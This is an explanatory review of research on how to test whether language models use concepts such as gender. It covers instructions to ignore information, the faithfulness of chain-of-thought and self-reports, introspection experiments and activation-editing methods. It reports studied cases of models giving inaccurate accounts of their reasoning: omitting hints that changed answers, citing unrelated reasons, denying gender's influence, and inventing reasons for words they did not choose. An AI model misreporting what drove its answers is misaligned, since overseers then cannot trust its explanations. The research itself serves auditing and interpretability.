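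For GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral, the instruction roughly tripled or quadrupled the flip rate. It may have made these models more sensitive to gender, perhaps by drawing attention to demographics, or it may have made their ratings less stable for any patient. Young and Matthews didn't test the instruction on descriptions without demographics, which they would have needed to do to tell these explanations apart. Mistral's flips were almost evenly balanced, with a ratio of 1.05, which suggests instability. GPT-4.1-Nano's ratio fell from 1.11 to 0.80, so the instruction may have tilted its ratings against men.

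### Ignoring what a model learned in training

Sometimes a model is told to ignore information it learned in training, rather than information in the prompt. For example, researchers may want to test how well a model predicts events without waiting years for the outcomes. They can ask about events that have already happened and tell the model to use only what people knew before a certain date. But a model that learned the outcome in training may use it anyway.

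*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on about 470 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. About 200 were resolved before the earliest training cutoff, so all the models had probably seen the outcomes. The other 275 or so were resolved after the latest cutoff, so no model could have. The prompt told each model to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. A prompt cannot remove knowledge from a trained model, so the later questions stood in for a baseline in which the models did not know the outcomes.

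Li and colleagues scored the predictions with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a model that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Without the instruction, the models did much better on the earlier set of questions than on the later one. If the instruction had stopped them from using what they had learned about the events, they should have scored about the same on both sets. It closed 48% of the gap overall, 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn heavily reported events, such as elections, more deeply, which makes that knowledge harder to suppress.

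Human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, a much smaller gap, which suggests that the later questions were not much harder. Li and colleagues also looked at questions from the last three months of 2024, after GPT-5.1's training data ended but before DeepSeek-V3.2's did. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 0.204, although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions new to both.

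Reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, did worse at this task. Their average gap between earlier and later questions was 0.086, compared with 0.064 for the other models. When Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067. Yet 98.8% of the reasoning models' written reasoning did not mention events after the cutoff. A model's written reasoning can therefore follow the instruction while its prediction still benefits from the information it was told to ignore.

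Single answers are harder to interpret. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 1.00 and cited ratifications it should not have known about, which is plainly hindsight. Li and colleagues also point to a Gemini model's 4% estimate for a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by the start of 2024, but a careful forecaster who didn't know the outcome could have given the same figure.

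### Why reasoning sometimes helps

An earlier experiment, *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), found that reasoning models were better at pretending not to know about later events. It told models to answer multiple-choice questions as if their knowledge ended at a given date. One question asks when the Tokyo Olympics took place, with a cutoff of 2018. COVID-19 delayed the games to 2021, but someone in 2018 would have answered 2020. When a question asked directly about something that changed after the cutoff, the models switched to the earlier answer about 82.5% of the time. When the later event affected the answer only indirectly, as in the Olympics example, they switched about 19.2% of the time. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, succeeded on about 70% and 50% of these indirect questions.

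The different tasks may explain why these results conflict with those of Li and colleagues. A reasoning model can recall the pandemic, realize that it isn't supposed to know about it, and choose 2020. That counts as a success, but the model has used its knowledge of the pandemic to work out what someone without that knowledge would say. A model that has to give a probability for an uncertain event has no obvious uninformed answer to switch to.

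The same could happen in hiring. A model that tends to mark women down might respond to "ignore gender" by adding a little to every woman's score. If it added the right amount, its answers would match the blinded baseline, even though it had used gender both to lower women's scores and to raise them.

The wording of the instruction also makes a large difference. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked models to restate the cutoff in one short sentence before answering. On the indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 64.6%, while "Let's think step by step" lowered it to 25.1%. They suggest that open-ended reasoning leads the model to recall the facts it should leave out.

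They also told Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to ignore everything after a cutoff and asked it whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred. The cutoff was never later than the year of the event, so the correct answer was always "No". The model answered correctly 72.0% of the time with a plain instruction, and 89.5% of the time when it first restated the cutoff and then recalled relevant facts from before it. Since the model knew the same history in both cases, the difference came from how well each prompt got it to comply. If one version of "ignore gender" fails, another might work, so a failure doesn't measure how strongly the model depends on gender.

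### What deletion cannot remove

A blinded baseline is less reliable if the deletion leaves other clues to what was removed. If "Candidate 4471" replaced Margaret's name on her résumé, the women's rowing team listed there would still reveal her gender. Young and Matthews point out that clinical notes have the same problem, because the name of a medicine or the way a patient describes a complaint can hint at who the patient is.

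Deleting more can remove information needed for the decision. Young and Matthews removed age along with name and gender, although age matters in triage. DeepSeek's agreement with the human ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.535 to 0.446. If an answer changes after such a deletion, the cause could be gender, age or both.

Some concepts can't be removed from a prompt by deleting a particular passage. A model might infer that it is being tested because the scenario is unusually tidy, the incriminating email is easy to find, and the people involved don't behave quite like real colleagues. No single sentence contains the idea "this is a test", and a researcher who rewrote every hint of it would have a different scenario. Telling the model to ignore the possibility of a test would put the idea into the prompt, perhaps for the first time.

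## Can a model report what influenced its answer?

A researcher who can't delete a concept from a prompt can still ask the model whether it mattered. In the hiring example, the firm could read the reasons the model gives with its verdict, or ask it afterwards, "Did the candidate's gender affect your answer?" Either way, the firm has to check the model's report against its behaviour.

### Hints that change the answer

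Many models write a chain of thought, a step-by-step argument, before they answer. To test whether it mentions what affected the answer, researchers add an influence whose effect they can measure. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts that favored a particular answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. These cues shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning models, using hints. When a hint had changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

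Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts both experiments and extends the second to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. The procedure was:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Pick a wrong option at random and ask again with a hint that points to it, for example that a Stanford professor believes it is correct.
3. If the model switches to the hinted option, count the hint as having influenced it.
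4. Have another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the chain of thought relies on the hint.

The five hints that added text changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of the total. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. By model, this share ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

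DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, against 39% in the earlier experiment. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The scoring method can matter just as much. A second classifier, which searched for telltale phrases and used a panel of models only if it found none, put acknowledgement of the professor hint at 97.3%, compared with 53.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. The phrase search counted any mention of the professor, while Sonnet had to judge whether the argument depended on the professor's belief.

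The rate also depends on whether one reads the chain of thought or the final answer. In a rough keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero.

### How much a mention reveals

These rates measure how often a model mentions a hint that changed its answer. Someone auditing a single explanation needs to know how likely it is that the hint changed the answer, given that the model mentioned it. Suppose a hint changes 100 out of 400 answers, and the model mentions it in 80 of those 100 cases and in 240 of the other 300. The model then mentions the hint 80% of the time whether or not the hint changed the answer, so a mention is no evidence that it did. Young scored only the cases where the answer had switched, so the results do not rule this out.

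A missing mention is also open to interpretation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that it may show only that the explanation is incomplete, since no short text can list everything that affected an answer. To test this, they drew many explanations for the same question. If c of n explanations mention the hint, the probability that a random set of k includes at least one that does is:

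1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With the professor hint and k = 16, the formula's value was close to 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, but below 0.5 for two small Llama models. Sampling more explanations made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or was a set of black squares beside an option.

The 0.9 could come from a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of independent attempts, because the probability of at least one mention in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. Such a model can write an explanation that includes the hint, but a person who reads one explanation will probably not see the hint.

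Zaman and Srivastava have better evidence that a chain of thought can affect the answer even when it doesn't mention the hint. When they replaced such chains of thought with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings. The hint may therefore have influenced the reasoning, which then influenced the answer, but someone reading the chain of thought would not see the hint's role.

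### Asking about a known cause

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three reasoning models what had influenced their answers. They had the models make lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, and inserted a sentence into each model's reasoning that told it to leave out an obvious choice. Some of these sentences gave a plausible reason, such as that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name, and others gave an extreme one, such as hatred of humans. The obvious choice appeared in over 99% of lists without the insertion and in 7% to 44% with it, depending on the model and the reason.

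They then asked, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?" Qwen3-235B acknowledged the plausible reasons 70.9% of the time and the extreme ones 17.9% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 did so 35.3% and 5.1% of the time, and the smaller Qwen3-8B 14.2% and 1.0%. In the other cases, the models usually gave unrelated reasons, such as wanting to cover a range of fields.

DeepSeek-R1's 35.3% acknowledgement rate for plausible reasons may be too low. Hao and colleagues report a follow-up answer for every run with an insertion, including the 43.6% of plausible-reason runs in which DeepSeek-R1 kept the obvious choice and so had no omission to explain. If none of those runs counted as acknowledgement, the rate among real omissions would be 35.3/56.4, or about 63%. The same correction raises the rate for extreme reasons only to about 7%. Both kinds of reason were in the model's reasoning, so the difference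 suggests that a model's report depends on how acceptable the cause sounds, as well as on whether the model can find it.

### When the label says "No Influence"

Liu, Yu and Liu (2026), in *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, wrote 3,600 dilemmas in which two people propose different decisions, each favouring a different value, such as security or achievement. In one version, a man makes the first proposal and a woman makes the second. Another version swaps only their genders. The researchers prompted the model to choose a decision and to label gender's effect on its choice as direct, indirect, absent or impossible to determine.

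The table's second column gives the share of decisions that changed when the genders were swapped. The third column gives the share of those changes in which the model sided with the woman both times, and the last column gives the share in which it chose "No Influence" for at least one of the two versions.

| Model | Decisions changed | Sided with the woman | "No Influence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.4% | 84.9% | 100% |
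| Qwen3-Max | 5.6% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 9.4% | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| GLM4-9B | 5.7% | 85.9% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7% | 68.8% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.9% | 77.6% | 4.9% |

Liu and colleagues had no paraphrase baseline, but if the changes were random, a model would side with the woman in about half of them. The three Qwen models sided with the woman in more than 96% of the changes, and almost always labelled gender as having no influence. Researchers have found a similar mismatch in explanations of hiring decisions.

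The Llama models chose "Indirect Influence" about 90% of the time, so their low figures in the last column don't show that they were better at detecting gender's influence. A model that chose this label every time would score zero in that column, even though its labels would be worthless. To be useful, the label would have to appear more often when gender changed the decision than when it didn't.

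To label gender's effect correctly, a model must predict what it would have decided if the genders had been swapped, although it sees only one version. The previous section's experiments on missing images and text suggest that models are poor at such predictions. Asking for the label may also alter the decision. When Liu and colleagues omitted this request for Qwen3-Max, the share of changed decisions rose from 5.6% to 7.4%.

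### Adding a concept to the activations

In the experiments so far, the cause was somewhere in the text, so a model could identify it by reading. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, put the cause in the activations of Anthropic's Claude models instead:

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, and record its residual stream just before it replies. Subtract the average for other words, which leaves a concept direction for this one.
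2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on some trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about, while adding the concept direction at one layer.

Adding a concept direction in this way is called steering. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before using the concept word, named the right concept, and wrote coherently. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, and other Claude models less often. In 100 trials without an injection, the publicly released models never reported one. Some internal variants, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, often gave false alarms. Models not trained as assistants did no better with an injection than without one.

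To check whether steering just makes a model more likely to answer "yes", Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers "no". Steering did not increase the number of "yes" answers.

In one failed trial, the injected concept clearly affected the reply, though the model reported nothing unusual. After Lindsey injected "ocean", Opus 4.1 replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

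In another experiment, Lindsey showed the model a sentence, forced its reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had added the direction for "bread" to its activations while it read the sentence, it more often claimed to have intended the word, and in the examples he gives it invented a reason. Adding the direction after the forced reply did not have this effect. The model's report therefore depended on its earlier activations, but its claim to have intended the word was false, because Lindsey had chosen it.

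### Detecting an edit or detecting something odd

In Lindsey's main experiment, the model's activations were unusual in every trial with an injection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a model could therefore succeed by detecting that something was odd, without detecting that anyone had changed its activations. They added a third condition, "gaslighting", in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept and must keep bringing it up, but nobody edits the activations. They tested openly available models because outsiders can't edit Claude's activations.

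With only two possible answers, "injected" or "not injected", Google's Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in none of the unaltered trials, 10.9% of those with steering, and 48.5% of those with the gaslighting text. But "injected" may have been the closest available answer to a strange prompt. Singh and colleagues therefore also let the models answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. With one of the two wordings they tried, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

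| Condition | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Gaslighting text | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |
| Steering | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |

Llama often detected the steering, reporting some kind of interference in 77.8% of those trials. But it called the interference an injected thought in only about half of those reports (40.2/77.8), compared with 38% of its reports of interference after the gaslighting text (17.3/45.0). The actual kind of interference had only a small effect on the kind Llama reported, and the results varied widely between concepts. With the other wording, Llama performed near chance and tended to answer "injected thought".

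These results show that the models' reports are poor evidence of where an anomaly came from, but they don't show the same for Claude. Lindsey's test was stricter in one respect because the model also had to name the concept, which it couldn't do from a general sense that something was odd. Other researchers have found this step difficult to reproduce. Singh and colleagues describe work by Lederman and Mahowald in which models detected an injection but often guessed a common word instead of the right one.

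Lindsey had already acknowledged that the mechanism might be shallow and specialised, and that he had not directly shown that the model represents its own state. Singh and colleagues accept that he defines introspective awareness functionally, but object to the stronger conclusion that the term suggests. They think that even a model that passed their three-way test might not be monitoring itself, because a simple circuit could produce the words "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector was unusually long. They think researchers will also need to examine the internal mechanism, and cite *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, as a first step.

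### Checking reports against a known cause

Models can sometimes report what influences their choices with some accuracy. In an experiment described by Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose flats, holidays and other things for imaginary people. Each person had random weights for five attributes, and the training examples showed the choices but not the weights. When asked how much each attribute mattered, the trained models gave answers that correlated at about 0.5 with the weights behind their choices, compared with near zero for the original models. The trained models may have recalled a learned fact about their preferences instead of observing a decision as they made it. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlation to about 0.75. Training can also teach models to detect steering.

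An activation edit lets researchers run a similar check on a single answer. The hiring firm could edit the representation of gender, keep the cases where the verdict changes, and ask the model whether something about gender had affected its answer. It would ask the same question in runs without an edit, and in runs where the prompt mentions gender but the verdict stays the same. Suppose the model answers "yes" in 40% of the edited runs and 10% of the others. If half of all runs are edited, 80% of its "yes" answers are correct. But for every 100 runs of each kind, it answers "no" in 60 edited runs and 90 others, so 40% of its "no" answers are wrong. A "yes" would then be a good reason to investigate further, but a "no" would be only weak evidence that gender had not affected the answer.

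If the model also answered "yes" in 40% of the runs that only mentioned gender, its report would reflect the topic of the prompt, and the firm should disregard it. Lindsey notes that injecting concepts puts a model in a state unlike any that occurs in training or deployment, so even a good result might not hold in ordinary use.

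## How is a concept found and changed in the activations?

Before the hiring firm can edit its model's representation of gender, it has to find it. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, surveyed more than 130 papers on changing a model through its representations, and they separate the work into identifying a representation and controlling it. A test of whether the model uses a concept needs both, and it usually goes like this:

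1. Collect texts that differ in the concept, such as résumés of women and résumés of men.
2. Run the model on them and record its activations.
3. Estimate a concept direction from the difference between the two groups.
4. Choose the layers and tokens at which to edit.
5. Run the model on a new text, such as Margaret's résumé, and edit the activations as the model computes them.
6. Compare the output with that of an unedited run.

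### Estimating a direction

The simplest estimate is the difference in means. Write μ_w for the average activation on texts about women and μ_m for the average on texts about men. Then:

d = μ_w − μ_m

u = d / |d|

Dividing d by its length |d| gives u, which has a length of one. Multiplying the matching numbers in an activation h and u, then adding the results, gives the projection h·u, which is h's position along u.

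For example, suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (1.6, 1.3) for women and (−0.2, −1.1) for men. The difference is (1.8, 2.4), which has length 3, so u = (0.6, 0.8). If Margaret's résumé produces h = (2, 1), its projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The average for women also has a projection of 2, and the average for men has −1.

Averaging over many résumés cancels out individual differences, but not differences between the groups. If most of the women in the sample were nurses, u would combine gender with occupation. A direction can therefore have the same confounds as a counterfactual prompt.

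Researchers can also take the weights of a linear probe as the direction, or use principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, start from the difference in means but divide each number in it by that number's standard deviation across texts. Otherwise, a few very large numbers could dominate the direction.

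### Where to read and where to edit

A 500-token résumé in a model with 40 layers produces 20,000 residual-stream vectors, and the results depend heavily on which ones researchers record. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, tried to steer three models to mention a topic such as coffee, write in a particular style, refuse requests or talk nonsense. They varied only where they recorded the activations. Steering succeeded 47.6% of the time on average when they used the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, just before the reply. It succeeded 19.8% of the time when they averaged over the tokens of a reply that already showed the behaviour. They conclude that the best directions come from activations that represent what the model is about to do.

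This advice suits someone who wants to control a model, but it can mislead someone testing whether the model uses a concept. Just before the verdict, the activations may already represent "Yes" or "No". If the model tends to favour men, the difference in means at that token would include the verdict as well as gender, so an edit could change the answer simply by changing the represented verdict. Ye and colleagues also report the best result from a search over layers and strengths. A researcher who searches for the largest effect should measure its size on new texts, because the search favours settings that did well by chance.

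Researchers must also choose where to edit. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, edited every token at a single layer near the middle of the model, since editing a poorly chosen layer had no effect or produced nonsense. Such an edit changes only one direction, so later layers may rebuild the concept from information in other directions. Karvonen and Marks edited every token at every layer, which makes rebuilding harder but is more likely to disturb something else.

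### Adding, removing and setting a value

Steering adds a fixed multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + αu

With α = 1, Margaret's activation changes from (2, 1) to (2.6, 1.8), and its projection rises from 2 to 3. With α = −3, the activation becomes (0.2, −1.4), and its projection falls to −1, the average for men. But an activation that started with a projection of 3.5 would fall only to 0.5 with α = −3. As Marshall and colleagues point out, the result of steering depends on how strongly the text already expressed the concept.

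Projection removal subtracts whatever lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

For Margaret, this gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has a projection of zero.

Zero may sound neutral, but here it is closer to the average for men (−1) than to the average for women (2). It could be much worse. If the averages were 9 and 12, a projection of zero would be unlike anything the model normally computes. Marshall and colleagues note that typical activations often lie far from zero, and that a model rarely represents a concept as completely absent. Their alternative is affine editing, which moves the projection to a chosen value b:

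h′ = h − (h·u − b)u

To make gender neutral, we can set b to the midpoint between the two groups' average projections:

b = ½(μ_w·u + μ_m·u) = ½(2 − 1) = 0.5

Margaret's activation then becomes (2, 1) − 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.1, −0.2). The same formula performs projection removal if b = 0, and gives Margaret's activation the average value for men if b = −1.

Karvonen and Marks adjust race and gender together toward their midpoints by subtracting one term for each. If the two directions overlap, each subtraction also slightly shifts the projection onto the other, so neither projection ends up exactly at its midpoint.

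Whether the edit changes the answer depends on what the rest of the model reads from the activation. Suppose a later component multiplies the activation by the weights (1, 0), which means that it reads only the first number. Its result falls from 2 to 1.1 after the affine edit, so it used the concept. Now suppose that another component has the weights (0.8, −0.6):

before: 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1

after: 0.8 × 1.1 − 0.6 × (−0.2) = 1

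Its weights are at right angles to u, so changing the activation along u doesn't change its result. A probe could still read gender from Margaret's activation, even though this component doesn't use it.

In a real model, many components use each activation and pass their results through non-linear steps, so researchers run the rest of the model and look at the output instead of inspecting the weights one by one.

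### Removing what a linear probe can read

A probe may still be able to read gender after the removal of one direction, because other directions can carry part of the same information. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, dealt with this by repeating the removal, a method called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
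2. Remove the direction that the classifier relies on, so that it can no longer tell the texts apart.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

A classifier's nullspace is the set of vectors that its weights map to zero. Removing the classifier's direction moves every activation into that set.

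Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on vectors that represent single words. At first, a linear classifier perfectly separated words associated with men from words associated with women. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%. But a small neural network, which can combine a vector's numbers in non-linear ways, still reached 85.0%. A language model's later layers are non-linear, so they might also recover a concept that no linear probe can find.

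The protection also applies only to the dataset as a whole. A classifier might fail to predict gender across a full set of biographies but succeed among the nurses alone. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore suggest training each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen occupation.

Each round can also remove unrelated information that lies along the same direction. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection along the difference in means removed gender information about as well as 35 rounds, while changing the relationships between other words less. The difference in the number of projections is larger for concepts with many possible values. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, removed information about 41 grammatical relations from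 BERT. The iterative method took 779 projections, and the method based on means took 41.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier trained with a convex loss function, as the standard ones are, can do no better than one that ignores the activations if and only if every group has the same average activation. Equal averages are enough because replacing each activation with its group's average never increases the classifier's average loss. If the group averages are equal, this replacement makes all the activations identical, so the classifier can't use them to tell the groups apart.

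Many edits make the averages equal. The paper's method, also called LEACE, is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. P then keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result from the original activation.

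An invented example shows what the rescaling achieves. Suppose the first number in each activation is the candidate's gender (+1 for women, −1 for men) plus seniority, and the second number is seniority alone. The sample has equal numbers of men and women, and seniority averages zero in both groups. A senior woman might have the activation (4, 3). The group averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference in means points along the first number. Removing that direction gives (0, 3), which deletes both gender and the seniority in the first number. LEACE accounts for how the two numbers vary together. Their difference, 4 − 3 = 1, is the gender, so LEACE subtracts only that from the first number and leaves (3, 3).

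Karvonen and Marks also rescale their direction, but they don't undo the rescaling when they apply the edit. Their direction therefore doesn't point exactly from one group's average to the other's, and the edit can leave some difference between the groups.

Some linear measures can still detect a concept when the groups have equal averages. Suppose the projections for three women are −1, −1 and 2, and those for three men are all 0. Both groups average zero, but two of the three women score below every man. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point about measures based on ranking. It also describes newer methods that do more than equalize averages. Some try to make the activations statistically independent of the concept, and another, SPLINCE, preserves the relationship between the activations and the model's task.

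In a network with many layers, the concept can reappear after an edit. *LEACE* therefore introduces concept scrubbing, which applies the edit to each layer in turn. Scrubbing requires a label for every activation. Parts of speech are easy to label because every word has one, but in a résumé it is less clear which tokens should be labeled "woman".

### Copying a value from another run

Instead of calculating a new value, a researcher can take one from another text. In activation patching, the firm runs the model on Jason's résumé and saves some of its activations. It then runs the model on Margaret's résumé and puts Jason's values in their place. Since the model produced the copied values itself, they are at least realistic for Jason's text. But a whole vector includes everything that distinguishes Jason's résumé from Margaret's at that point. To copy only the value along the concept direction,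 the firm would use:

h′ = h_Margaret + (h_Jason·u − h_Margaret·u)u

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows why copying individual numbers can fail. Its example is a tiny network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers "true" only if both are 1. The network computes two internal numbers and answers "true" if their sum is more than 1.8. These numbers are about (−0.34, 0.94) for the inputs (0, 1) and about (0.60, 1.28) for (1, 1).

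Suppose we want to change only the first input's value inside the network, from 0 to 1. If we copy the first internal number from the (1, 1) run, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network still outputs "false". The copy fails because the network's weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each internal number is a mixture of both inputs. Without knowing this, we might conclude that the network doesn't represent the first input separately. If we rotate the internal numbers back, swap the first one and then restore the rotation, we get (0.60, 1.28). The sum is now 1.88, and the network correctly outputs "true".

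In this network, the researchers knew the rotation. Distributed alignment search learns one from data:

1. Write down a hypothesis about how the model solves a task, precise enough to predict the output after any swap.
2. Rotate the activations for two texts, swap some of the rotated numbers and reverse the rotation.
3. Run the rest of the model and compare its output with the prediction.
4. Adjust the rotation to make the two agree more often, and repeat.

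The swapped numbers define a learned subspace, which can contain several directions. Geiger and colleagues score it by the share of swaps that produce the predicted output. In the original method, the researcher chooses how many numbers to swap, but a later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns this number too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general form that can use any reversible transformation instead of the rotation.

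The hiring firm can't say in advance what verdict a swap should produce, because that is what it wants to find out. But it could train the rotation on the question "Is the candidate a man or a woman?", where the right answer after a swap is obvious, and then swap the same subspace to see whether the verdict changes.

A subspace can get a perfect score without representing the concept it is labeled with. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by only one word, such as "dog" and "mammal". They found a subspace that seemed to represent whether the first word implies the second, and every swap had the predicted effect. When they looked more closely, they found that the subspace contained the identities of the two words, and the model could still work out the relationship from those.

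### Features learned without labels

All these methods start with a concept that the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions from unlabelled activations, and researchers work out afterwards what each one represents. It is a small network that describes each activation as a sum:

h ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here c is a constant vector, each d is a direction the autoencoder has learned (called a feature), and each f measures how strongly that feature is active. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the activation accurately while keeping most of the f values at zero, so each text activates only a few features.

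To find a feature for gender, the firm could look for one that is active on résumés of women and inactive on those of men. It could then change the feature's value from f to f* while leaving the rest of the activation alone:

h′ = h + (f* − f)d

By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, sparse autoencoders worked on models with billions of parameters. Their survey also lists several problems: some features duplicate one another, some split a concept into parts, and a second autoencoder trained from a different random starting point may learn different features. If the model spreads gender over several features, changing one of them removes only part of the concept.

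### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines concept directions by their effect on the model's output. Its method, the Jacobian lens, assigns one direction to each token in the model's vocabulary.

If we slightly change one number in an activation at an early layer, the numbers in the final layer change too. The Jacobian is the table of these rates of change. It differs from text to text, because a model may use the same concept in different ways. The lens therefore averages it over 1,000 prompts, and over the effects of each token's activation on that token and all later ones:

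J = average of (change in final activation ÷ change in activation at this layer)

The model uses a matrix U to turn its final activation into token scores. The product UJ connects the earlier layer to those scores. Its row for "Soccer" is the lens vector for that word, which shows which changes to the earlier layer's activation make the model more likely to say "Soccer", now or later, in an average context.

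The lens can also read an activation:

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(Jh))

Norm is the rescaling the model applies before its final step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, even if none appears in its reply.

To edit a concept, researchers can steer along its lens vector or remove the projection onto it. They can also exchange two concepts. For soccer and rugby, put the two lens vectors side by side in a matrix V and calculate:

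c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the amount of each of the two vectors in the activation. These two amounts are the coordinates c, and "swap" exchanges them.

Suppose the vector for soccer is (1, 0, 0), the vector for rugby is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (3.6, 0.8, 5). The activation contains 3 units of soccer and 1 of rugby, plus 5 in a direction unrelated to either:

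3 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 5) = (3.6, 0.8, 5)

After the exchange, it contains 1 unit of soccer and 3 of rugby:

1 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 5) = (2.8, 2.4, 5)

The 5 stays the same. Ordinary projections would have given the wrong amounts because the two vectors overlap. The activation's dot product with the soccer vector is 3.6, which includes a contribution from the rugby component.

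In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. It answered "Soccer", but when researchers replaced soccer with rugby in its activations at every token, it answered "Rugby". The lens picks out directions that make the model say particular words, which makes this result less surprising. A stronger test would be to ask the model for something that follows from the concept, such as the number of players in a team.

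In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that the vocabulary expresses as a single token. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they shift to the next word of the reply, so edits belong in the layers between. The lens also captures only part of a representation. The researchers used Lindsey's method to build concept directions and found that combinations of lens vectors typically accounted for only 6–7% of the directions' variance, although this small part had most of the influence when the model named the concept. If an exchange has no effect on a verdict, the model may still have used the part of the representation that the lens misses.

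### What removal, exchange and addition test

Researchers can use most of these methods to remove a concept, exchange its value for another or add more of it. Removing the concept tests whether the model needed it for this answer. Exchanging its value tests whether that value determines the answer, for example whether the verdict would change if the activations represented a man. Adding more of the concept tests only whether the model can respond to it.

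Margaret's projection, p, is 2. Removal sets p to the midpoint, 0.5, and exchange sets it to the average for men, −1. Addition increases it by 4, to 6. The table shows how the answers can differ, using three invented ways in which a model's score for a candidate might depend on p.

| Score | No edit | Removal | Exchange | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p itself | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 6 |
| Distance between p and 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
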